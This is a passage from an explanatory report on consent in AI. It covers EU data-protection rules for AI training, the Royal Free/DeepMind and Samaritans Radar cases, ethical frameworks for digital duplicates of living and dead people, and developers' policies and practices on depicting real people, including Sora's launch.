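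The benefit to users hardly affected the result. Meta emphasised how useful its AI would be to large numbers of people, but the judges considered its purpose mainly commercial. They relied on the importance of the data to Meta, the limited intrusion and users' chance to object. They also gave weight to the EU's stated aim of leading the world in trustworthy AI. Because the proceedings were urgent, the ruling was preliminary and the judges could not refer questions to the Court of Justice.

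### Proposed changes to the rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding provisions on AI training to the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. National governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new Article 88bis would state that organisations may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when developing and operating AI. They would still have to weigh people's interests, and people could object under the existing rules whatever ground the organisation relied on.

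*AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy campaign group noyb, calls the change a "digital expropriation" and argues that the law would automatically assume that an AI company's interest prevails. It adds that the safeguards in the text already apply.

Cornelißen's reading seems closer to how the provision works, because the provision refers to a ground that includes the balancing test. But noyb's worry is reasonable. The Cologne judges already counted European AI policy in Meta's favour, and a law that expressly approved of AI training would give the next court a stronger reason to do the same. Europe's data protection authorities also think the clause is unnecessary. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a joint statement with the supervisor of the EU's own institutions, points out that legitimate interests can already be a ground for AI in some cases. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject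 Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that the authorities want the clause to mention the three-step test explicitly if it stays.

None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Germany had pressed for more deregulation, so its vote was not a vote for stricter consent. (noyb, however, lists Germany as a supporter of the governments' position.) The Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla wants real deregulation, and they have more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

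### Health data and biometric data

Legitimate interests alone do not allow an organisation to use what the GDPR calls special categories of data, which include information about health, religion, sexuality and political opinions. The organisation also needs one of a list of exceptions, such as explicit consent, medical care by professionals bound to secrecy, or the person having obviously made the information public herself.

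This is a problem for AI developers because any large collection of posts will mention somebody's illness. The Cologne court held that if a developer collects such data unintentionally, the ban takes effect only when the person asks for its removal. The governments' proposal would also allow sensitive data that enters a training set incidentally. Cornelißen explains that a company finding such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the system's answers and away from third parties.

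Biometric data falls under the stricter rule when an organisation uses it to identify someone. In 2017 HMRC, the UK's tax authority, began asking callers to repeat a phrase so that it could recognise their voices in future. The system was meant to give them quicker and safer access to their accounts, but HMRC did not clearly tell them they could decline. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, ordered HMRC to delete the voice data of about five million people who had not given explicit consent.

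A bank that compared a suspicious call with a customer's old recordings would need explicit consent or another exception too, even if it saved her from fraud. Yet a company that cloned her voice to read out articles would probably face only the ordinary three-step test, because it wouldn't be identifying her from the recordings. If benefit to the person were the standard, the bank would face the lighter requirement. The European authorities support a new exception for biometric checks that remain under the person's sole control. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments' position also includes provisions on sensitive data in biometric verification and AI training.

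### The Royal Free hospital and the Streams app

In September 2015 the Royal Free, a hospital trust in London, agreed to give patient records to Google's AI company DeepMind, which was developing an app called Streams. The app applied a standard formula to blood tests and alerted doctors when a patient's kidneys might be failing. Acute kidney injury is dangerous and hospitals often notice it late, so there was good reason to hope the app would help patients.

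The transfer began that November and covered about 1.6 million people. The records went back five years and could reveal HIV infections, abortions and drug overdoses. Most patients knew nothing about it until *New Scientist* reported on the agreement in April 2016.

The hospital said it had patients' implied consent because the app was for direct care, meaning the treatment of individual patients. Doctors in Britain usually rely on implied consent when they show a patient's notes to a colleague who is treating her. But DeepMind received the records while it was still testing whether Streams was safe. In February 2017, Fiona Caldicott, then England's National Data Guardian for health, told the hospital that testing an app was not direct care and that implied consent was therefore not an appropriate basis for sharing the records.

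The ICO agreed in July 2017, finding that the hospital had broken the Data Protection Act 1998, then in force. The hospital had not told patients enough for them to object, and the regulator was not satisfied that a safety test needed 1.6 million records. A person who had come to the emergency department years earlier would not expect the hospital to use her file to test a mobile app, even one built for a good purpose.

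A patient who goes to hospital signals that staff may treat her and read her notes, but she signals nothing about software testing. The hospital was presuming that patients would not mind, and calling this implied consent made it sound as though they had agreed.

It was also unclear how much those 1.6 million people would gain. Someone who had broken a wrist in 2011 could benefit from Streams only if she came back with failing kidneys. In 2019, Connell and colleagues found that staff recognised kidney injuries sooner with the app, but found no clear improvement in patients' recovery compared with another hospital.

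The ICO required the hospital to establish a proper legal basis for future tests, assess the effects on privacy and commission an independent audit, but did not fine it. The law firm Linklaters completed the audit in 2018 and found that the hospital's use of the app at the time was lawful. In 2019 the ICO said it had no further concerns.

Andrew Prismall, a patient, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone in the records. He dropped his first claim, under data protection law, after the UK Supreme Court rejected a similar mass claim against Google in 2021. He then sued for misuse of private information. The High Court dismissed that claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024.

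Neither court held that the benefits of Streams excused the transfer. Because Prismall wanted to represent all 1.6 million people without examining their individual circumstances, he could rely only on what they had in common. Some had visited the hospital once for something trivial, and others might have discussed their treatment publicly, so the judges could not assume that they all had viable claims. Patients with highly sensitive records might have done better suing alone, but few people will pay for a lawsuit when they haven't seen anyone misuse their records.

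### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, launched a free app called Radar on 29 October 2014. A subscriber connected it to her Twitter account, and it scanned the tweets of everyone she followed for phrases such as "hate myself" or "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it emailed her the tweet with advice on offering support, but it did not tell the person who had written the tweet.

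More than 3,000 people subscribed within days. Each of them might follow hundreds of others, so reports at the time put the number of monitored accounts at about 1.6 million.

Many of the people the charity wanted to help objected. Some used Twitter to talk to others with depression, and said they would now write less freely. An abusive former partner could also subscribe and receive an alert whenever his victim was at her most vulnerable. At first only organisations could remove their accounts from the scan. Samaritans soon let individuals opt out, but people had to know about the app to do so.

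The charity replied that the tweets were public and that it was not legally responsible for the data passing through the app. It argued that even if it was responsible, exemptions were likely to apply because vital interests were at stake. But nearly all of these people could have answered a request for consent, and the app monitored them constantly in case a crisis arose. The Court of Justice's later reasoning about Meta would count against such general precautionary monitoring, although Meta, unlike Samaritans, is a business.

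An app meant to help people can also be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million people tweet while at serious risk, and that an app detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would send 800 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about one alert in thirteen would be correct.

Over a thousand people signed a petition against the app. Samaritans suspended it on 7 November, nine days after the launch. In March 2015 the charity closed it permanently and said it would delete the data. The ICO concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with data protection law, even though the tweets were public. Because the app had closed, no court had to rule on the argument about vital interests.

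Samaritans could have kept much of the benefit by letting people ask for their own tweets to be watched. They could also have chosen which friends would receive the alerts, since someone who would welcome a message from her sister may be horrified by one from her manager. Fewer people would have joined, and some of those most at risk might never have signed up, but watching tweets secretly also risked driving such people away from Twitter, where they asked for help.

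### Unread forms and missing patients

Defenders of legitimate interests argue, with good reason, that consent often protects people poorly. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that the average American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch later asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child.

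A person who clicks "agree" without reading may have less protection, because the company can say that she accepted the risk. If the company relies on legitimate interests instead, it has to justify the use, and a regulator can reject its reasons even if most people would have clicked "agree".

Requiring consent can also distort the data. Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that a Canadian stroke registry had asked patients for permission to include them. Nurses obtained it from 39% of eligible patients in the first phase and 51% in the second. About 7% of the patients who joined died in hospital, compared with 22% of those who did not join. A model trained only on those who agreed would have greatly underestimated how deadly strokes are, which might have harmed future patients.

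This second argument is stronger for medical registries than for most AI products. Many of the missing stroke patients were too ill to answer or died before anyone could ask. A company that trains a speech model may need a wide range of accents, but it can recruit and pay more speakers from the groups it lacks. Unread forms show that long forms are bad, but the people who skip them may still have a view. Since 2021, Apple has made iPhone apps ask in a short message whether they may track the user across other companies' apps and websites. Most people have said no, although advertisers had long maintained that people liked the personalised advertisements that tracking made possible.

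### Who does the weighing

The main objection to legitimate interests is that the organisation that wants the data is the first to apply the test. It describes its own purpose, estimates the benefit to others and decides whether a less intrusive method would work just as well.

The GDPR limits this by requiring organisations to record their reasoning and be able to defend it, and large fines give them a reason to take care. But regulators can examine only a fraction of these assessments, and often do so late. The Royal Free completed its privacy assessment only after the transfer had begun, and a journalist brought the arrangement to public attention. Samaritans learned of the dangers to vulnerable users mainly after the launch, from the users themselves.

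Because regulators questioned Meta's plans before training began, users got more protection than the company had originally offered. Meta postponed the plans for almost a year, improved its objection process and removed some identifying details. This will not satisfy users who think Meta should have asked them first. Medical researchers who want to work without consent already need approval from an independent board, and legislators could require something similar of developers who want to use millions of people's data.

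An outside reviewer's approval would be a poor substitute for consent when a developer wants to use one identifiable person's voice, such as a presenter's. She could read a one-page letter asking for permission in a few minutes, and her refusal would not bias a dataset.

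## AI simulations of the living and the dead

Legislators wrote most publicity and data protection law before anyone could build a convincing chatbot of a particular person. Ethicists have since proposed rules for such digital duplicates, and two of these proposals give consent very different roles.

### Danaher and Nyholm's five conditions

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm looked for a principle that most people could accept whatever their other moral views. As Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025) explain in *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems*, they hold that people may create and use a duplicate if it meets five conditions:

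1. The person copied gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
2. It has at least some positive value.
3. People who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
4. Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
5. The situation does not call for the real person's presence.

Under the consent condition, the person must know who is copying them and why, and should be able to try the duplicate, and veto it, before the public uses it. They may withdraw consent at any time, and the developer must ask for it again before changing what the duplicate is or does. Danaher and Nyholm think a chatbot of the philosopher Daniel Dennett met all five conditions. Researchers built it with his explicit agreement, to see whether experts could distinguish its answers from his.

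The value condition is much easier to meet. A man who makes a duplicate of himself for his own amusement meets it. The value may go to anyone, but a fraudster's own profits don't count. Kozlovski and Makhortykh think this threshold may be too low, given the environmental harm from AI and the harsh conditions of some data workers.

Danaher and Nyholm suspect that reducing the risks is the hardest condition to satisfy, because software is easy to copy and a person who loses control of a duplicate may never regain it. The condition about presence excludes cases like a husband sending his duplicate to chat with his wife every evening, because she wanted his attention as well as the conversation.

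Suppose the app company built a chatbot that answered subscribers' questions as the retired presenter would. Her $20,000 would help the chatbot meet the value condition, but so would the subscribers' enjoyment, even if she got nothing. Consent is a separate condition, and paying her more would not satisfy it.

### What follows when consent is missing

Danaher and Nyholm claim that a duplicate is permissible if it meets all five of their conditions. They do not claim that each condition is necessary, so a duplicate that fails one may still be permissible. The company can't use the principle to defend the presenter's chatbot, but anyone who condemns the chatbot needs a further argument, such as the one from sovereignty, because the principle alone doesn't show that the chatbot is wrong.

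Danaher and Nyholm's conditions are sufficient for a duplicate to be permissible, but readers easily mistake them for requirements. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, for example, presents them as obligations on creators. Danaher and Nyholm partly invite this reading by also suggesting that a duplicate becomes less permissible the more conditions it fails. That suggestion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from a list of sufficient conditions.

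They also resist an exception for duplicates used only in private. An employee may pin a picture of his boss to his bedroom door and throw darts at it, which might suggest that he may also build a duplicate of her to insult in private. They reply that the duplicate would need far more of her data and might not stay private.

Danaher and Nyholm think that anyone who duplicates a dead person should normally have obtained that person's consent while they were alive. They assume that the dead keep some interest in how others use their identities, and that this interest weakens with time. If nobody obtained consent, they suggest that nobody may duplicate the person for a period similar to copyright, which commonly lasts about 70 years after an author's death, although they are not committed to the exact figure. After that, anyone may do so. They would consider exceptions during the period, for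 instance if researchers had a public interest reason to duplicate a well-known politician.

### A framework based on harm and proportionality

*Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, including Nyholm, 2026) starts from harm instead. The paper grew out of a meeting of experts in Singapore in September 2025, according to an earlier version, *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025).

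Their framework has two tiers. The main considerations are harm and proportionality, which roughly means whether the risks are reasonable given the duplicate's purpose. The supporting values are permission to use the person's information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access, and their weight can vary between medicine, education, memorials and entertainment. A lack of permission therefore counts against a duplicate but need not be decisive.

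An invented example shows how the two proposals could lead to different verdicts. A small museum wants a chatbot of a lighthouse keeper who died 20 years ago and left the museum his letters. Schoolchildren would ask it about storms and shipwrecks. A sign would tell them they were talking to an AI system, and the chatbot would run only inside the building. The keeper never agreed to be simulated and has no living relatives.

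The chatbot would not satisfy Danaher and Nyholm's principle, because the keeper did not consent. He also died well within the 70-year period they set, so they would probably tell the museum not to build it unless it qualified for an exception. Under Hurshman and colleagues' framework, the museum has a good case for building it, because the risk of harm is slight, the children learn something and few people have access.

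The more permissive verdict seems right here, but it is harder to accept if the letters show that the keeper took the job to get away from people and dreaded being talked about. The children would learn just as much, and no living person would be worse off. I think most readers will still feel that the museum should stop, but a harm-based framework supports that conclusion only if going against a dead man's wishes harms him or if permission matters a lot in education.

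Sebastian Porsdam Mann, who co-wrote the paper, takes a firmer line in sciencenews.dk's *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan*, where he says that "you should always have consent before making a personalised language model".

### Whether the dead can gain or lose anything

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. If he is right, the museum can't harm the keeper. But a developer who relies on this argument can't also claim that a lasting memorial benefits the dead, because if a flattering duplicate can be good for a dead woman, a humiliating one can presumably be bad for her.

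Opponents of Epicurus reply that people can lose things without experiencing the loss. A man whose friends secretly despise him has a worse life than he thinks, even if he never finds out. People also want things that may happen only after they die, such as their children growing up safely. *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to digital duplicates. A duplicate can't let a dead mother enjoy her son's piano recital, but it might finish the long letter of advice she was writing for his 18th birthday.

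This seems the best account of how a duplicate could benefit someone who has died, but it makes the benefit depend on what she wanted. If she had abandoned the letter because she thought her son should make his own mistakes, finishing it would not benefit her.

It is harder to say when the dead are worse off. Suppose a woman campaigned against gambling all her life, and a casino uses a duplicate of her ten years after her death. She no longer exists by then, and the casino did nothing to her while she was alive. The philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg argued that the victim in such cases is the person as she was when alive. On their view, the woman was already worse off while alive because her hope of keeping her name away from gambling was going to fail, although nobody knew it yet. Critics find it strange that a future event could make a contented person's life go worse.

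*Data After Death*, a review about burn patients' records, describes another view, that people may persist as "informational entities" whose reputations and relationships others can still affect. This view explains what a duplicate might damage, but it doesn't prove that damaging a reputation harms a person who no longer exists.

Someone who agrees with Epicurus that the dead can't be harmed can still object to many duplicates, because relatives may suffer and living people may dread what others will do with their voices after they die. In Enoch's terms, a dead person can no longer exercise sovereignty but may have done so while alive by leaving instructions. *Deepfakes and Beyond* (Kozlovski, 2025) mentions proposals to let people put a "do not bot me" clause in their wills.

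### Surveys on recreating the dead

In August 2023, Masaki Iwasaki asked 222 American adults about Catherine, a fictional woman in her twenties who dies in a car crash. Her friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, recordings and pictures. Respondents judged the plan first without knowing her wishes, then again assuming her parents had agreed. Iwasaki then told a random half that Catherine had agreed while alive and the other half that she had refused.

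| What respondents knew | Share who found it socially acceptable |
|---|---|
| Catherine had refused | 3% |
| Nobody knew her wishes | 11.3% |
| Nobody knew her wishes, but her parents agreed | 27% |
| Catherine had agreed | 58% |

Her own consent made far more difference than her parents' consent, but even when she had agreed, about four in ten respondents did not call the recreation acceptable.

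In the survey, 28% of respondents said they would have agreed in Catherine's place, and 59% said they would not. Iwasaki tentatively concludes that an opt-in rule is better. Gill's method of counting mistakes supports this conclusion, although it favoured opt-out for organ donors. If 100 people with these views died without leaving instructions, opt-out would allow the recreation of 59 who were against it, while opt-in would leave out 28 who were willing. However, the sample was small, and people might be more willing to accept a modest family memorial than an android ordered by friends.

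A newer American survey suggests that they are. *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* reports broad support for educational uses and family-controlled memorials, but overwhelming opposition to commercial or political uses, even by relatives. It proposes that courts presume permission for family memorials and education unless there is evidence against it, and require explicit consent for everything else.

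Companies have also run surveys, which are weaker evidence. According to Now Toronto, the estate-planning company Willful found that 76% of respondents in Ontario would not want their partner turned into a "griefbot", a chatbot of someone who has died, and 6% would want to use one. TechRadar's *Our mind isn't a dataset* reports an EduBrain survey of 3,000 people in which a third of millennials and a quarter of Generation Z wanted to preserve themselves with AI. These results are compatible, since a person may like the idea of leaving a duplicate of themselves and still not want to talk to their partner's.

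### A chatbot of a dead parent

Suppose a ten-year-old girl's father dies, and her mother uploads his messages and voice notes to a service that builds a chatbot of him, which is meant to benefit the girl. There is some evidence that such chatbots, known as griefbots, comfort people. In a 2026 University of Colorado Boulder study, all the grieving participants who tried one said they would do so again, according to OrthoAtlanta's *AI Can Create 'Ghosts' Of Lost Loved Ones*.

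But wanting to use something again doesn't prove that it helps. Smithsonian Magazine's *Would You Chat With an AI Ghost of a Deceased Loved One* reports that some participants feared becoming dependent on the chatbots. Manning, one of the researchers, lost his sister when he was a child. He told the University of Colorado Boulder it was "a very scary thought" that at 11 he might have talked to an imitation of her late at night, unsupervised.

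People can agree to or refuse an AI simulation of themselves if someone asks them before they die. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes how James Vlahos recorded about a dozen hour-long interviews with his terminally ill father and used them to build a "Dadbot" that replied with stories, jokes and edited recordings. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases so that a company could synthesise his voice. His consent did not settle whether his wife would use the result, and she was unsure whether she ever would. By contrast, Joshua Barbeau used old messages to simulate his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, and Shi and DiFranzo found no public record that she had agreed to it.

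If the girl's father left no instructions, her mother speaks for both him and the child. She probably knows better than anyone what he would have wanted, but she also badly wants her daughter to feel better, which may affect her judgement of his wishes.

Companies that offer such services may not check what uploaders tell them about the person represented. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public pages of 93 services, including memorial sites, griefbots and tools for cloning living people. They found that 53 relied on the uploader's word. Information about consent or authority was missing, vague or otherwise inadequate for 82 services, and the same number explained poorly how anyone could object. The services may have safeguards that the pages did not mention.

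*The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) would require both evidence that the father intended to have a duplicate and consent from those who use it. Danaher and Nyholm's principle would not permit the chatbot without his consent either. Under Hurshman and colleagues' framework, the danger to the girl could matter more than her father's silence about a duplicate, and that seems the right priority. A mother worried about both could start with his real messages and recordings, which contain only his own words.

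A therapist could also supervise the use of an avatar. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) suggests using avatars in the "empty chair" exercise, in which a bereaved person speaks to the dead person as if they were sitting opposite. It also suggests that making the avatar could be therapeutic, as making a scrapbook can be.

### Duplicates of Holocaust survivors

The last survivors of the Holocaust are dying while denial and distortion spread online, so museums and teachers have a strong reason to keep survivors' accounts vivid. Students and the public would benefit most. Survivors who testified so that people would not forget could benefit too, as the mother does from her finished letter.

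Many Holocaust survivors have already consented to recorded interviews. Kozlovski and Makhortykh describe an American video archive that began collecting testimonies in 1979 and a much larger collection that the Shoah Foundation started in 1994. But letting students watch her interview does not mean a survivor has agreed to let a model compose new answers in her voice. Developers can ask survivors who are still alive. For those who have died, Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask whether next of kin may consent. A daughter can't testify to what her mother saw, even if she can report that her mother wanted schools to use the recording.

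Testimony is especially valuable because the speaker was there. A system that matches a student's question to a recorded answer preserves this value, whereas a generated answer is only a guess about what the witness would have said. If the guess gets a date or a place wrong, deniers can exploit the error. The simulation would then undermine the goal of a survivor who wanted people to know the truth.

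The 70-year period fits this subject badly. Anne Frank and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, both died in 1945, so under Danaher and Nyholm's suggestion, nobody has needed prior consent to duplicate either of them since 2015. Their other conditions still apply, and are needed. When Kozlovski asked a Himmler chatbot what the Holocaust was, it replied that it was a tragic event and that "we" were committed to preventing another. That answer misleads students about a mass murderer, and would do so even if he had consented to the chatbot.

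### A dead victim in an Arizona court

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI version of her brother spoke to the court. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the AI version explained that AI had recreated Pelkey and told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

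The judge sentenced the defendant to ten and a half years. On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing because the judge had relied on the video, which was unreliable. In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, Gault (2026) quotes the court's concern about "undue emotional weight" and Wales's response that "Chris' sentiment does not change".

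The video benefited the family, who could show the court the man they had known. It may also have served Pelkey's wishes, if he would have wanted to forgive his killer in public. The risk fell on Horcasitas, who could get a longer prison sentence because of words Pelkey never spoke.

Wales was in a good position to say what her brother was like. Relatives and friends had already spoken at the hearing as themselves, and if she had said "I think Chris would forgive you", everyone would have understood it as a sister's belief. The video presented that belief through Pelkey's own face and voice. It included a statement that it was artificial, which satisfied Danaher and Nyholm's transparency condition, but the judge still relied on it too heavily.

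Even if Pelkey had left written permission for his family to recreate him, the figure's words would have been no more reliable as evidence of his views. Both proposals can explain why his consent would not have solved this problem, since both require considering people other than the one copied.

### A patient who confronts a simulated attacker

The last case is hypothetical and involves a living person. A woman is still afraid of a former colleague who assaulted her years ago. Without his consent, her therapist builds a duplicate of him from his photographs and voice recordings so that she can tell it, in a safe setting, what he did to her.

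Only the patient benefits, so the therapist can't argue that the attacker gains. Only he can speak for himself, but asking him might put the patient in danger, and letting him refuse would give him power over her treatment.

*“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* defends a presumptive right not to be simulated, which strong enough reasons could override. It accepts that nobody has a right not to be imagined, so the woman may picture her attacker in an empty chair. On this view, a simulation differs because it turns his identity into something outside her mind that responds to her. The concern is more serious because someone could copy or circulate the simulation.

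Kozlovski discusses a private use that seems much worse, taken from the philosopher Paula Sweeney, in which John makes a duplicate of his former partner, Abigail, to continue their relationship. Sweeney thinks this is intuitively a form of harassment because it traps Abigail in a relationship she wanted to end. John and the patient both simulate a living person without consent for their own relief, but John is overriding Abigail's decision to leave him, whereas the patient is trying to recover from what the attacker did to her.

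The attacker still has some right to complain about how the AI duplicate of him is used. He would have a fair objection if the clinic published a video of it confessing to things he had never admitted. He may also never have had a trial, and a patient can be mistaken about who attacked her. His remaining interests are mostly in keeping the invented words private and out of any legal case. A therapist can protect these interests by staying in the room, storing the duplicate securely and deleting it after treatment.

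With those safeguards, Hurshman and colleagues' framework could well permit the therapy. Danaher and Nyholm's principle does not show that it is permissible, but since consent is not a necessary condition, they could still accept it as an exception. The therapist should first try a figure of similar build with an ordinary synthetic voice, because copying the man is unnecessary if that helps the patient just as much.

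## Developers' rules for depicting real people

A therapist who wanted a duplicate of her patient's attacker would probably build it with a commercial AI service, so she would have to follow that company's rules as well as the law. Usage policies and terms of service bind customers, who can lose their accounts for breaking them. Some developers also publish a document on how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. When a customer says that the person depicted consented, the model has to respond without confirmation that this is true.

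### OpenAI's consent rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This would rule out a photorealistic fake interview but not an obvious cartoon. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are stricter, requiring customers to have "express consent and all necessary rights" before they reproduce anyone's likeness with the company's image and video tools, or anyone's voice with its synthetic voice tool. The terms make no exception for copies that fool nobody, so a realistic but clearly labelled video of a politician, made without consent, could satisfy the usage policies and still break the service terms.

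The word "express" excludes presumed, hypothetical and predicted consent. Neither document has an exception for copies that benefit the person copied. OpenAI may exempt particular partners from its usage policies for uses that benefit society, but it reviews each case itself, so a customer can't claim the exemption by predicting that a friend will be pleased.

OpenAI's products have not always matched its written rules. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator in March 2025, it let users depict adult public figures unless those figures opted out, which treated their silence as consent. Yet that July, in *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI told users not to edit pictures of any real person without explicit consent.

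The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told models to assume that users have the rights to any material they supply for translation, summary or similar work, partly because a model often lacks the context to judge. If a user's intent was unclear and no other rule required refusal, the model should usually assume good intent. It should never question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. However, OpenAI banned sexual deepfakes outright.

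On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A woman in somebody else's photograph is affected, but a model can attend to her circumstances without anyone getting her consent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

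OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for models to pursue on their own judgement. A model that cloned a singer's voice because it expected her to benefit would be making the kind of decision OpenAI doesn't want models to make.

### Anthropic's rules on deception

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* relies less on consent. Users may not impersonate real people to attribute content to them falsely or to mislead an audience about its origin, but they may create clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction. An earlier Anthropic policy prohibited deceptive impersonation "without consent or legal right". Dropping those words gives audiences more protection. If a senator lets a campaign group publish AI-written letters as his own, the letters mislead his readers even though he consented.

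The person depicted gains less from this kind of rule. A novelist who hates appearing in a clearly labelled parody can't use the rule to stop it, although she may have other remedies if it harasses her or exposes private information.

Consent matters more in Anthropic's privacy rules. Users may not track people's online activity or create intimate images of them without their consent. They may track people who have agreed to it, and Anthropic gives fraud detection on a financial account as an example. A bank that compared a suspicious call with a customer's old recordings could therefore cite this exception only if she had agreed to such checks, even if the comparison saved her from a severe financial loss.

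In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic instead asks Claude to weigh considerations such as privacy, creative expression, the severity of a possible harm and whether the people at risk have accepted it. A benefit to the person depicted could count, but the only evidence of it will usually be the user's claim.

### Google, Meta, xAI and ElevenLabs

Other developers' policies also differ in whether they focus on consent, deception or existing legal rights.

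| Policy | What users may not do | Exceptions and special cases |
|---|---|---|
| Google's generative AI policy (December 2024) | Impersonate anyone, living or dead, in order to deceive and without explicit disclosure | Google may allow educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses, or uses whose substantial public benefit outweighs the harm |
| Meta's policy for its Llama models (2025) | Impersonate another person without consent, authorisation or legal right | People can run Llama on their own computers, where Meta can't see what they do |
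| xAI's acceptable use policy (2025) | Violate someone's privacy or right of publicity, or depict their likeness pornographically | Legal exceptions, such as those for news and satire, limit the right of publicity |
| ElevenLabs' policy for its voice-cloning service (2025) | Copy a voice without consent or legal right | ElevenLabs blocks some political candidates' voices and licenses some dead actors' voices from their estates |

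None of these policies excuses a copy because it benefits the person copied. Google's exception comes closest, but it concerns benefit to the public.

The retired radio presenter's protection depends largely on which approach a company takes. If the app told listeners that the voice was artificial, it would not deceive them, so it would not break Google's rule on impersonation, though it might break Google's separate rule on personal data and biometrics. ElevenLabs would require her consent even if the voice were clearly labelled as artificial.

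Most of these rules, as written, protect private people and public figures equally. But a company can program its filters to block a famous name or face, and it has no list of everybody's neighbours and classmates. A private person is therefore easier to copy unnoticed, and she is less likely to have a lawyer or an agent to protect her interests.

### How companies check consent

Many companies take the user's word that he has the right to use someone's likeness. To make a quick voice clone with ElevenLabs, a user uploads a short recording and ticks a box to confirm that he has the right to use it. For its more accurate professional clones, however, ElevenLabs asks the speaker to read a text aloud and compares the result with the uploaded recordings. Google's custom voice tool requires a recording of the speaker reading a set consent statement.

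The American non-profit Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025. Four of them, including those of ElevenLabs and Lovo, had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent, and testers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio. Making users tick a box to confirm they have consent still has some use, because the company can close the account of a user who lied. But by then the voice has already been copied, and the person copied may never find out.

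Companies also break consent rules themselves. In August 2025 Reuters found flirtatious chatbots of Taylor Swift and other celebrities on Meta's platforms. The celebrities had not agreed to be depicted, and a Meta employee had made some of the chatbots.

### Sora and the people who had not opted in

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, on 30 September 2025. Its "cameo" feature let living people control whether others put them in videos, but there was no such control for the dead. Users soon made fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, copyrighted characters could appear unless their owners opted out, and OpenAI would not accept a single request covering all of a studio's works. The company had criticised opt-out proposals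 as hard to implement.

Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rights holders could opt in instead. Two large talent agencies opted their clients out anyway, and one of them, United Talent Agency, called the app "exploitation, not innovation" (Fortune, 2025).

Zelda Williams said that videos of her late father, the comedian Robin Williams, were "not what he'd want", according to SiliconANGLE's *Open AI to crack down on deepfakes after backlash in Hollywood* (2025). In mid-October OpenAI stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his family complained. It said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but let representatives of the dead ask it to block their likeness. King's daughter Bernice replied that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech".

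IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* quotes OpenAI's statement that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control". But the company's rule for dead people was opt-out, which works badly for someone who left no organised estate. King's family could get the company's attention within weeks, but a forgotten labour organiser with no children has nobody to opt out on their behalf.

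Sora's rules already protected the actor Bryan Cranston, but users made videos of him without his consent, and he took the matter to his union. On 20 October OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against copying voices and likenesses without express consent and promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). The union's president, Sean Astin, welcomed the commitment to opt-in. But No Film School's *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints* noted that users could apparently still make videos of dead celebrities.

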